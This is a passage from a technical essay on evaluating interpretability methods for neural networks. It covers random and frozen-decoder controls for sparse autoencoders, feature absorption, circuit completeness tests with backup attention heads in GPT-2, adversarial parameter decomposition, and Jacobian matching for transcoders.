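The first four measures don't include a splice score, and explained variance is a poor substitute because later layers are far more sensitive to some directions than others. Korznikov and colleagues also spliced the reconstructions into the model and plotted the loss and KL divergence. They describe the frozen decoder and frozen encoder as showing "modest degradation" compared with trained SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder came close to trained SAEs with the older ReLU design and sometimes did better.

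That is suggestive but far from conclusive. The ReLU design had the worst loss recovered of the seven that Karvonen and colleagues tested, so matching it is a weak standard. "Modest" is also hard to interpret without a figure in nats, since a rise in loss that barely changes loss recovered can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute.

The other objection is that the soft-frozen decoder still learns a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction is less than $10^{-315}$, and infer that the control can't align with real features. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has 36% of its squared length free, since $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to where it started. This alignment is only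 partial, but it is far higher than the 0.09 or so expected by chance.

Their follow-up shows how much the freedom matters. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves about 10% of the squared length free, the explained variance was still 0.691, compared with 0.430 for the same kind of random directions with no freedom. A soft-frozen SAE is better described as partly trained than as meaningless, so its good scores are weak evidence that a meaningless decomposition can pass. The frozen decoder is a much cleaner control for a splice, although the version with directions spread like real activations also takes some information from the data.

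### An SAE for an untrained network

A researcher can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 parts from each SAE, then scored how well each description predicted where its part was active.

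For the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. The random networks had learned nothing, so this result casts doubt on treating readable parts as a sign that an SAE has found what the network learned.

Heap and colleagues themselves discuss a good reply, which is that the SAEs may be describing simple structure that is really there. Suppose the network's input is a sum of a few directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$, a sum of equally few directions with the same strengths. A random network can therefore pass on information about which word it received, and an SAE can recover it.

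Two of their results support this reply. When they gave the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word had a different input each time, the interpretability scores fell to about chance. They also measured how many distinct tokens activated each part. In the trained networks, the parts became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while in the random networks they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. For example, one part in an untrained network was active on the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or shoes.

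In their online announcement of *SAEBench* (updated March 2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that SAEs for the trained version of Pythia-1B generally scored significantly higher than SAEs for a random version. This suggests that a broader set of measures separates the trained and random models better than descriptions alone. They warn that most of their measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, so the result doesn't refute Heap and colleagues.

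An untrained network can't serve as a control for a splice, because it predicts text very badly with or without an SAE, which makes loss recovered meaningless. In the same study, when Heap and colleagues gave an SAE far fewer directions and only four active parts, loss recovered and explained variance fell clearly, but the interpretability score hardly changed. Readable descriptions therefore can't replace a splice, though a good splice score still doesn't guarantee that the parts reflect anything the network learned.

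### Learned, but wrong

Random decompositions are the easiest wrong decompositions to reject. A trained SAE is more likely to be wrong in a way that training favours. To study such errors, researchers need data whose correct decomposition they already know.

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations with 100 entries each by adding together an average of 20 out of 3,200 random directions, which served as the features. They trained four SAE designs, each with the correct number of directions and active parts. In the simpler version of the experiment, where all features were equally frequent, the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of parts for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), which let that number vary, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3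 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

In the more realistic version, some features appeared thousands of times more often than others. The reconstructions from all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%.

The missing features were almost all rare. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the occasions on which a feature is active, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while lacking more than nine-tenths of the dictionary. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a respectable reconstruction can be badly incomplete. (It is also an extreme case. An explained variance of 71% is lower than most researchers would accept, and the features were active independently of each other,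 which is not true of language.)

Reconstruction was a better way to rank SAEs on Korznikov and colleagues' second synthetic benchmark, which has correlated features. The last column gives the average similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction.

| Design, 20 active parts | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
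| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here the order is the same in both columns, but the absolute level of explained variance is still misleading, since a value of 0.80 went with very poor recovery.

A wrong decomposition sometimes even reconstructs the data more accurately than the correct one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE limited to 5 active parts. It had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE they built from the true features, with the same limit, had an error of 4.88.

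The reason is that features occur together. Take two features $A$ and $B$ of length 1, at right angles, and suppose that $B$ is present in 80% of the cases where $A$ is. An SAE that may use only one part when $A$ is present could use $A$ itself, which leaves an average squared error of 0.8. If it uses the mixture $A + 0.8B$ instead, the error is

$$0.8 \times (1-0.8)^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16.$$

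The mixture reconstructs much better but corresponds to neither feature. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed the SAE the correct number of active parts, 11, it found the true features exactly. With 18, it again learned some mixtures, though many of its parts were still correct.

This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by their fidelity at equal sparsity. If both SAEs have too few active parts, the one that mixes features more may score higher. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that about 200 active parts would suit the layers they studied in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, while many published SAEs have fewer than 100. The estimate depends on an indirect measure, but SAEs with about that many active parts also did best on sparse probing.

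A wrong decomposition can also reconstruct exactly as well as the right one. Suppose that a network represents a pig by adding a "mammal" direction $\mathbf{m}$ and a "pig" direction $\mathbf{p}$. An SAE can use one fewer active part by learning the single direction $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{p}$ for pigs and using $\mathbf{m}$ for all other mammals. The reconstruction is identical, so splicing it into the network could not reveal the change, but the SAE has a "mammal" part that is inactive on pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it occurs in practice. Karvonen and colleagues describe the typical case as a part that is active on 95% of the words starting with S and misses the rest for no apparent reason.

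### A language model with known parts

Results from artificial activations may not apply to a network that processes language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a test case that does process language. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. The output of each MLP is therefore a sum of 8 known vectors, the kind of sum that an SAE assumes. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Their descriptions scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss.

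They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 directions and 8 active parts. They then checked whether the learned directions matched the vectors that the neurons write.

| Method | Share of variance not reconstructed | Average similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

An error of 3.8% would normally count as an excellent reconstruction, but the SAE's directions were not close to the real ones. By chance alone, 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0.24 on this measure. The SAE's directions scored higher than that, but by less than half the gap between chance and a perfect match.

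The transcoder did better in every variation the researchers tried, including several in which its rule for choosing active parts differed from the model's. They suggest that the transcoder avoids convenient but wrong solutions available to an SAE because it has to predict the layer's output from its input. But even with 99% of the variance reconstructed, the match was far from complete.

The experiment is limited because the model is tiny, the comparison uses reconstruction error rather than spliced loss, and it assumes the neurons are the correct parts. That assumption is more reasonable here than in an ordinary network because the model was designed with it in mind.

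### Fidelity and the other measures

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers compare fidelity with other signs of quality. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features at several levels at once, did best on five of the eight at the usual levels of sparsity. They were slightly behind on loss recovered, ranking fifth of the seven designs when fewer than 100 parts were active, so a researcher who chose by that score would have picked a different design. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

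How much weight this disagreement deserves depends on how reliable the other measures are, and a later audit found problems with two of the five. Chanin (2026) reported the audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, having helped to build the suite himself. The first measure, spurious correlation removal, tests whether deleting a few parts can remove a bias from a classifier. The second, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether deleting the parts for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected. In some common settings, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin also tested a perfect SAE built from the true features of artificial data, and spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

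Chanin recommends dropping both measures. Some of the disagreement remains, because the Matryoshka design still leads on feature absorption and, at the larger sizes, on causal editing. In the audit, squared error also separated different SAEs more clearly and steadily than any other measure, which is a point in favour of fidelity. But a steady measure can still measure the wrong thing, and in the experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso a lower squared error meant worse features.

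### How large a margin over the null

A splice score would be easier to interpret if it started from a null decomposition instead of an ablated network:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{null}}$ is the loss with a frozen-decoder SAE of the same size and sparsity, trained on the same data. Suppose that the original loss is 2 nats, the spliced loss is 2.24, and loss recovered against zero ablation is 97.8%. If the null gives a loss of 3, the margin is 76%, so the learned directions remove most of the excess loss that the null leaves. If the null gives 2.30, the margin is only 20%, and loss recovered would be nearly as high with random directions.

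Nobody seems to have published the losses needed to calculate this for a large model, but the same calculation works for explained variance. The trained SAE of Korznikov and colleagues closes 74% of the gap left by evenly spread random directions, 66% of that left by directions spread like real activations, and 31% of that left by the soft-frozen decoder.

A trained SAE's margin over the null is evidence only if it exceeds the noise. Chanin calculates that when five repeated runs have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores need to differ by about $3.9s$ for the difference to be reliable. For sparse probing with one part, that threshold is 0.035, which is larger than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the headline comparison. SAEs trained from different random starting points also differ, so both the trained SAE and the null need several training runs as well as repeated scoring.

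Beating the null runs by more than noise shows only that training helped. For a splice score to be strong evidence, the pass mark should be well above every null run's score, and the trained decomposition should close most of the remaining gap. I know of no principled threshold for "most", but closing only 20% of the gap would be weak evidence that the parts are the right ones, however high the loss recovered.

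Beating a random control, even by a large margin, shows only that a decomposition is not random. The SAEs that found only 7% to 9% of the artificial features had still learned real structure, and they would probably have beaten any random control easily. To find out whether a test detects missing parts, a researcher has to remove some on purpose, much as geneticists test a rescue with a gene known to be faulty. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* in effect includes such a control. The average loss hardly changed when the researchers removed thousands of rarely used directions.

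## Enough to produce the output versus everything that is used

Removing parts can also show whether an explanation has left something out. If a set of parts is everything a network uses for some behaviour, then removing some of them should impair that behaviour as much in the whole network as it does when the set runs alone. If the whole network is impaired less, it must be using something else as well.

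### Removing the same parts from both

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) turned this idea into a formal criterion. The paper identifies the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about Anna and Tom. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that work in parallel within each attention layer. Some of these heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others pass this information on, and a group called the name movers copies the remaining name, "Anna", to the output.

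Wang and colleagues measured performance by the difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong name. A logit is the raw score a network gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The full network $M$ has an average logit difference $F(M)$ of 3.56, which makes the right name typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. When every head outside the circuit $C$ is replaced by its mean output, the logit difference $F(C)$ is only 0.46 lower. This tests sufficiency, although they call it faithfulness.

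Their criterion for completeness asks for more. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the heads in $K$ are ablated too. The sufficiency test is the special case in which $K$ is empty.

Wang and colleagues explain the need for this test with an imaginary network that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough to produce the output. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will see perfect performance when it runs alone. But if the researcher sets $K$ to all of $C_1$ and removes it from both the explanation and the network, the explanation is empty while the network still works through $C_2$, so the gap between their performance is as large as it can be.

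A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test easily. Wang and colleagues chose the subset $K$ in three ways and did the same for a simpler circuit with fewer heads.

| Choice of $K$ | Gap for the 26-head circuit | Gap for the simpler circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (sufficiency only) | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random sets of heads | Small | Clearly larger |
| A whole class of heads, such as the name movers | Small | Clearly larger |
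| Heads added one by one to make the gap as large as possible | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The simpler circuit did better on sufficiency and worse on completeness, so a researcher who looked only at the first row would have preferred the wrong explanation. In the last row, the 26-head circuit's gap of 3.09 is 87% of the network's whole logit difference, so it fails the criterion badly. But both circuits did about equally badly in the worst-case search, and only the milder tests showed that one was better than the other.

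### Parts that take over

To check for duplicates, Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads compensated. In the intact network, four of these backup name movers already behaved much like name movers, while the other four attended to different words. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step, led GPT-2 to develop these backups, but they did not test the idea.

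The network's weights are fixed, so it hasn't adapted as the parasite apparently did. Later heads receive a different input and compute a different output, and the effect disappears as soon as the name movers are restored.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured, on its own set of prompts, how much the backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

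A single sufficiency test misses this kind of backup because the circuit produces the right output without it. Ablating the backup by itself doesn't reveal it either. The paper proves that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a part that does nothing, so no score computed for one part at a time in the intact network can distinguish the two. To find the backup, a researcher has to ablate the name movers first and then look for heads that have become more important.

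*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the general pattern in terms of logic gates. Suppose that two parts feed into a third. How they combine determines which experiment can find them:

| Gate | What the output needs | Ablate one part in the intact network | Restore one part when both are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both parts | Output lost | Output still missing |
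| OR | Either part | No change | Output returns |
| ADDER | The sum of both | Output weakens | Output partly returns |

Circuit searches usually start from the intact network and ablate parts, so they can miss OR gates. Restoring parts to an ablated network finds OR gates but misses AND gates. A search meant to be complete therefore needs both methods.

Adding known backups to the circuit shrinks the gap. *Conditional Co-Ablation* took $K$ to be the three name movers and started from a circuit without backups, which had a gap of 0.47. Adding the eight heads that its method ranked highest cut the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. A cruder method, which picked the heads with the largest effect after the name movers were removed, cut it to 0.18. However, the effect of ablating the heads it picked was much less like that of ablating the documented backups. A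 small gap for one choice of $K$ therefore doesn't show that a method found the right heads.

### Parts that hold the output back

Explanations also tend to leave out parts that work against the behaviour. GPT-2 small has two heads that attend to the right name and then lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the prediction less confident, which avoids a very high loss when the network is wrong. The simpler circuit in the comparison above did not include these two heads.

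Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a larger example, language models of three to four billion parameters that infer the meaning of invented labels from a few examples in the prompt. About two dozen attention heads lower the score of whichever label came last. Ablating them nearly triples the model's average margin in favour of the right label, but also biases the model towards the most recent label.

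An incomplete explanation can do better on a task than the network it explains. A researcher looking for the smallest set of parts that gives the right answer a high probability will tend to discard parts that lower that probability.

### Pieces, importances and masks

Braun and colleagues make such omissions harder. In their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, a part counts as unused on some input only if the output stays the same whether that part is on, off or anywhere in between. The method works as follows:

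1. **Split the weights.** Write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces and a remainder, $W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top + \Delta$. Each piece reads the direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ and writes along $\mathbf{u}_c$, which makes it a rank-one matrix. A weight matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns. Braun and colleagues allowed 38,912 pieces for 24 matrices, and most of them ended up unused.
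2. **Predict the importances.** A second network reads the model's activations and gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
3. **Choose the masks.** Multiply each piece by a mask $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 is always fully on. A piece with an importance of 0.3 can be anywhere from 0.3 to fully on, and one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on.
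4. **Run the model with the masked weights** and compute the KL divergence from the original output.
5. **Adjust the pieces and the second network** to reduce that divergence.

Training also penalises high importances. Otherwise the second network could give every piece an importance of 1, and the masked model would be the same as the original. One smaller penalty discourages a large remainder, and another discourages pieces that matter on too many tokens.

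Ideally the divergence would be small for every possible choice of the $r_c$, but there are too many to check, so training uses two samples. In the first, each $r_c$ is random. In the second, an optimiser adjusts the $r_c$ step by step to make the divergence as large as it can, producing an adversarial mask. When Braun and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they could afterwards find masks that made the output worse than random, even though those masks changed only pieces that were supposed to be unimportant.

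### Why every combination matters

A sufficiency test switches off everything outside the explanation at once, which is only one of the possible combinations. In the four-layer model, more than 9,700 pieces are unimportant for a typical token, and the number of ways to switch them on or off has almost 3,000 digits.

The other combinations matter because pieces can cancel. If piece A raises the logit of "her" by 5 and piece B lowers it by 5, switching both off changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together will count both as unused. Switching off either one alone changes the logit by 5, so under the stricter rule neither piece can have an importance of 0.

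The rule also excludes the lookup table, which has one piece for each input. Take a tiny network with a single weight of 2, so that it outputs twice its input, and suppose the data consist of the inputs 3 and 5. A lookup table could use one piece with a weight of 2 for the input 3, and another with a weight of 2 for the input 5. Together they make 4, so a remainder of −2 brings the total back to the true weight. For the input 3, where the correct output is 6, the combinations give:

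| What is switched on | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The piece for 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Everything | 2 | 6 |
| The pieces for 3 and 5 | 4 | 12 |
| The piece for 3 and the remainder | 0 | 0 |

The lookup table passes when all the unimportant pieces are off and when they are all on, but fails in between. With thousands of inputs, even random masks would reveal the failure, because the other inputs' pieces would outweigh the right one.

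Braun and colleagues want the stricter rule mainly because it lets them combine explanations. Suppose the set of pieces $S_1$ explains the output on one text and $S_2$ explains it on another. If the unimportant pieces are harmless in any combination, $S_1$ and $S_2$ together still give the right output on both texts. A researcher could then build an account of the whole network from accounts of single prompts. The lookup table also fails this requirement, because its pieces interfere whenever two or more are on.

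Some evidence suggests that the rule works as intended. When Braun and colleagues trained decompositions with between half and four times the usual number of available pieces, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all their parts, however many they had, and many of these were narrower versions of the same part.

Wang and colleagues test an explanation by removing parts from inside it, while Braun and colleagues vary the parts outside it. The two tests detect different omissions, so the second is not a stronger form of the first.

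| What the explanation leaves out | Removing explained parts from both | Varying the unexplained parts |
|---|---|---|
| A redundant route to the same output | Detects it, because the network still works when the explanation doesn't | Can miss it, because the explained route always stays on |
| Two parts that cancel | Can miss them, because they still cancel in the damaged network | Detects them, because one can be on without the other |

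A weakness of the adversarial method is that it can miss a redundant route. In the earlier example of a model that adds 36 and 59 and also has a memorised table of sums, the table could have an importance of 0 whenever the other routes give the answer, and the penalty on importance encourages this. The table's weights would still be in the decomposition, but the account of that particular sum would leave them out.

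### The princess and the bracket

Braun and colleagues use the sentence "The princess lost her crown" to show how much the choice of masks matters. After "lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces responsible, they held the pieces fixed and searched for new importances that kept the probability of "her" high with as few pieces as possible. They ran the search twice, once with random and adversarial masks and once with every unimportant piece switched off.

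The search without an adversary found six pieces. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the next position. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The search with an adversary found 150 pieces, and a similar search for "The prince lost his crown" found 160.

| Pieces kept | Original model | All others off | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
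| 6, for "her" | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, for "her" | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 160, for "his" | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that the six pieces can promote "her" but can't suppress the rest of the model when it promotes other words. The six pieces give "her" a higher probability than the model does, and random masks improve the result further. The pieces also work at the same positions when "lady" replaces "princess". When Braun and colleagues ran the princess sentence with the corresponding six pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his", so the pieces clearly affect gender. But adversarial masks raise the loss on "her" from 0.53 nats to more than 7.6.

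The 150 pieces are much more robust, but they aren't complete either. Adversarial masks still lower the probability to 0.443, which Braun and colleagues take as a sign that the graph is missing something. The probability of 1.000 with all other pieces off also suggests this. The search rewarded a high probability for "her", but the original model gives 41% of its probability to other words, and the 150 pieces don't include whatever produces that 41%.

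One might object that an adversary working on a single sentence can exploit accidents of that sentence, and that a collapse to 0.0005 therefore exaggerates what the six pieces lack. The second example is useful because it includes an ablation of the original model with no adversary at all. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. The search with an adversary found 158 pieces, five of which write the output of the layer 1 attention at the last position. Braun and colleagues removed those five pieces and compared the effects:

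| Where they removed the five pieces | Probability of ">" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.547 | 0.015 |
| The 158 pieces, with all others off | — | about 1.000 |
| The 158 pieces, with adversarial masks | — | 0.021 |

This is Wang and colleagues' test with the five pieces as $K$. Without them, the original model loses the prediction almost entirely, but the 158 pieces running alone are unaffected because nothing else competes with what remains. A researcher who relied on those 158 pieces alone would conclude that layer 1 attention is irrelevant to closing the bracket. Adversarial masks restore the competition, and removing the five pieces then has an effect close to that in the original model.

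Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects a large share of published circuits, since most researchers find circuits by masking without an adversary. They demonstrate the problem on only a few prompts in one small model, but the mechanism is general, and the heads that suppress the output in GPT-2 and in Gao and Gao's models suggest that the problem is common.

### How much robustness to demand

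The decomposition is only robust to weak adversaries. Braun and colleagues gave the optimiser more and more steps to find a harmful mask and measured the KL divergence from the original output:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67 nats. A uniform guess could never give more than 10.8 nats, so after 160 steps the masked model does worse than a uniform guess. All of this damage comes from switching off pieces that are supposed to be unimportant.

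The decomposition therefore fails if the rule is applied literally. But Braun and colleagues argue that this is too strict, because it would also exclude decompositions that most people would accept. Suppose a network has 10,000 circuits that it isn't using on some input, and each still adds noise of either +0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random. The noise mostly cancels, and its typical total is $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. If an adversary switches off every circuit with negative noise, the remaining contributions, about 5,000 of them, add up to 50, which ruins the output even though no single circuit was doing anything worth explaining.

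When evaluating a decomposition, Braun and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same mask for a whole batch of texts. A circuit's noise is positive on some texts and negative on others, so the adversary can exploit it much less with a shared mask, but a real flaw in the decomposition would show up on many texts at once.

The method can also be too strict because it tests each rank-one piece separately. If a mechanism consists of two pieces that only work together, the adversary can switch off one and leave the other on, which is not a sensible intervention. Braun and colleagues do not know how much this matters in practice.

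Neither excuse seems enough to explain the figures above. The adversary had to keep each piece's setting fixed across 128 passages, and it still made the model perform worse than guessing. Random noise should have largely averaged out over that much text, so the decomposition probably has systematic faults. Braun and colleagues expect much greater robustness to be achievable.

They propose requiring robustness only to removals that someone would realistically want to make, on the texts they would choose. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would switch off the pieces that matter on biology texts, and the model should then behave as before on everything else. It would matter little if a finely tuned mask that nobody would choose could break it. They accept that unused circuits contribute slightly to the output, so leaving them out is not perfectly faithful.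 But the description becomes far shorter and still predicts almost everything a researcher would care about.

This is a good standard for editing a model, but a weaker one for completeness, because it requires only that the decomposition omit nothing that would affect the listed interventions. The most important omissions may affect only interventions that nobody thought to list.

Braun and colleagues also have not shown that their decomposition meets the practical standard. Random masks raise the loss only moderately, so most combinations are probably fairly safe. But an edit such as removing everything to do with biology switches off many related pieces at once rather than a random set, and related pieces are the most likely to depend on each other.

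A more direct approach would be to test the claim that explanations can be combined. Researchers could take the pieces that matter on one text, switch them on while the model processes an unrelated text, and check that the output stays the same. Repeating this over many pairs of texts would take little compute, and every combination would be one that a researcher might use. Braun and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this kind of merging, and they suggest that future adversaries should concentrate on such combinations. Good results on this test would be better evidence than withstanding another hundred steps of unrestricted search.

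## The same output by a different mechanism

A substitute for part of a network is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its output by the same steps as the original. A step here is an intermediate result that the network computes in one place and uses in another. Neither a low loss nor robustness to adversarial masks guarantees faithfulness, because both depend only on the final output.

Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on the level of detail. It can be correct to say that a model computes the last digit and the approximate size of a sum separately, then combines them, even if nobody knows how it computes the last digit. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since a substitute may copy some steps and replace others. In practice, differences in mechanism show up when someone alters an intermediate result or when the input is unlike the training data. A faithful substitute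 should respond as the original does in both situations.

### A transcoder that memorises

In Olah's toy model, a layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly the same two parts for each number. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical. This repeated input, $\mathbf{p}$, has a 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The layer handles $\mathbf{p}$ by the same rule as any other input, but the transcoder acquired an extra part that contributes

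$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b),$$

which recognises $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$. The ordinary parts for the first three numbers also changed, so that they stay silent on $\mathbf{p}$.

Memorising $\mathbf{p}$ lowers the sparsity penalty. The general rule uses three active parts on $\mathbf{p}$, while memorisation uses one, so the transcoder saves two active parts on 5% of its data. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depends on the frequency of the repeated input multiplied by the strength of the penalty. Memorisation has no benefit unless there is both repetition and a sparsity penalty.

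A simplified version with nonnegative inputs shows what the transcoder loses. One part computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and adds the result to all three outputs. Another computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1-0.6x_2-0.6x_3)$ and adds the result to the first output. The second and third outputs each have a similar part.

| First three numbers | Correct output | Memorising transcoder | Active parts, general rule | Active parts, memorising |
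|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 2 | 2 |

If most numbers in the data are zero, inputs like the one in the last row are rare, and the average error stays small.

### What the Jacobian reveals

On $\mathbf{p}$ itself, the two mechanisms give the same output, but they respond differently to a small change in the input. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three numbers at $\mathbf{p}$, the Jacobians of the layer and of the simplified transcoder are

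$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first number slightly changes only the first output of the layer, but it changes all three outputs of the transcoder.

Olah argues that the Jacobian is a natural place to look for mechanisms. In a ReLU layer it is a sum over the active neurons, $\sum_k \mathbf{d}_k\mathbf{e}_k^\top$, where neuron $k$ reads the direction $\mathbf{e}_k$ and writes $\mathbf{d}_k$. It therefore depends on both the weights and which neurons are active together. Unlike the raw weights, it doesn't change if someone reorders the neurons, or doubles a neuron's input weights and halves its output weights.

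This suggests a remedy, Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training objective:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

In the example above, the difference is 6, one for each wrong entry. Full Jacobians require too much computation for a large layer, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $\mathbf{v}$ and penalises the difference between the results, which has the same effect on average. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising part, but the ordinary parts for the first three numbers remained slightly inaccurate.

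This objective has a loophole. A transcoder part with very large weights that is barely active adds a lot to the Jacobian but almost nothing to the output or to a penalty on total activation. A penalty closer to a count of active parts makes such parts less likely.

A perfect match between Jacobians may not be desirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the active concept and nine small ones that are side effects of the sharing. A good explanation should leave those nine out. Matching Jacobians also can't show that two layers use the same mechanism, because any two layers that compute the same function have the same Jacobian everywhere. Olah presents all of this as an informal note with low confidence.

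### Jacobians of real transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how well the Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the MLPs they replace. For a public transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3.

Much of the shortfall in similarity comes from the transcoder having few active parts. If an MLP's Jacobian had 1,000 equally strong components and a transcoder reproduced 50 of them perfectly, the similarity would be only $\sqrt{50/1000}$, or about 0.22. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the MLP's own most active neurons, which are certainly part of its mechanism, the similarity only matched or slightly exceeded the transcoder's in the later layers.

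More worryingly, the similarity comes mostly from transcoder parts that nearly copy single neurons, reading and writing in almost the same directions. In the late layers of this model, these parts make up about 9% of the total but more than half of the activity. On their own they give the same similarity of 0.3, while all the other parts together reach only about 0.05. A part that faithfully combined several neurons should also raise the similarity, so the way the parts were sorted doesn't by itself explain the low figure.

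The other parts do respond to real patterns in text. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, there was a transcoder part that was most active on that phrase, while almost none of the phrases had a single neuron that was. But a part can detect a phrase in the layer's input even if the layer never uses that phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the network itself represents such features.

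They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting points. In the largest pair, with a million parts each, only about 22,000 parts had a close match in the other transcoder, and about half of those were near-copies of neurons. If both transcoders pass a replacement test with mostly different parts, they can't both be lists of the network's own parts. They could still divide up the same computation in different ways, but the low Jacobian similarity of the parts that don't copy neurons makes this less likely.

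### Two steps turned into one

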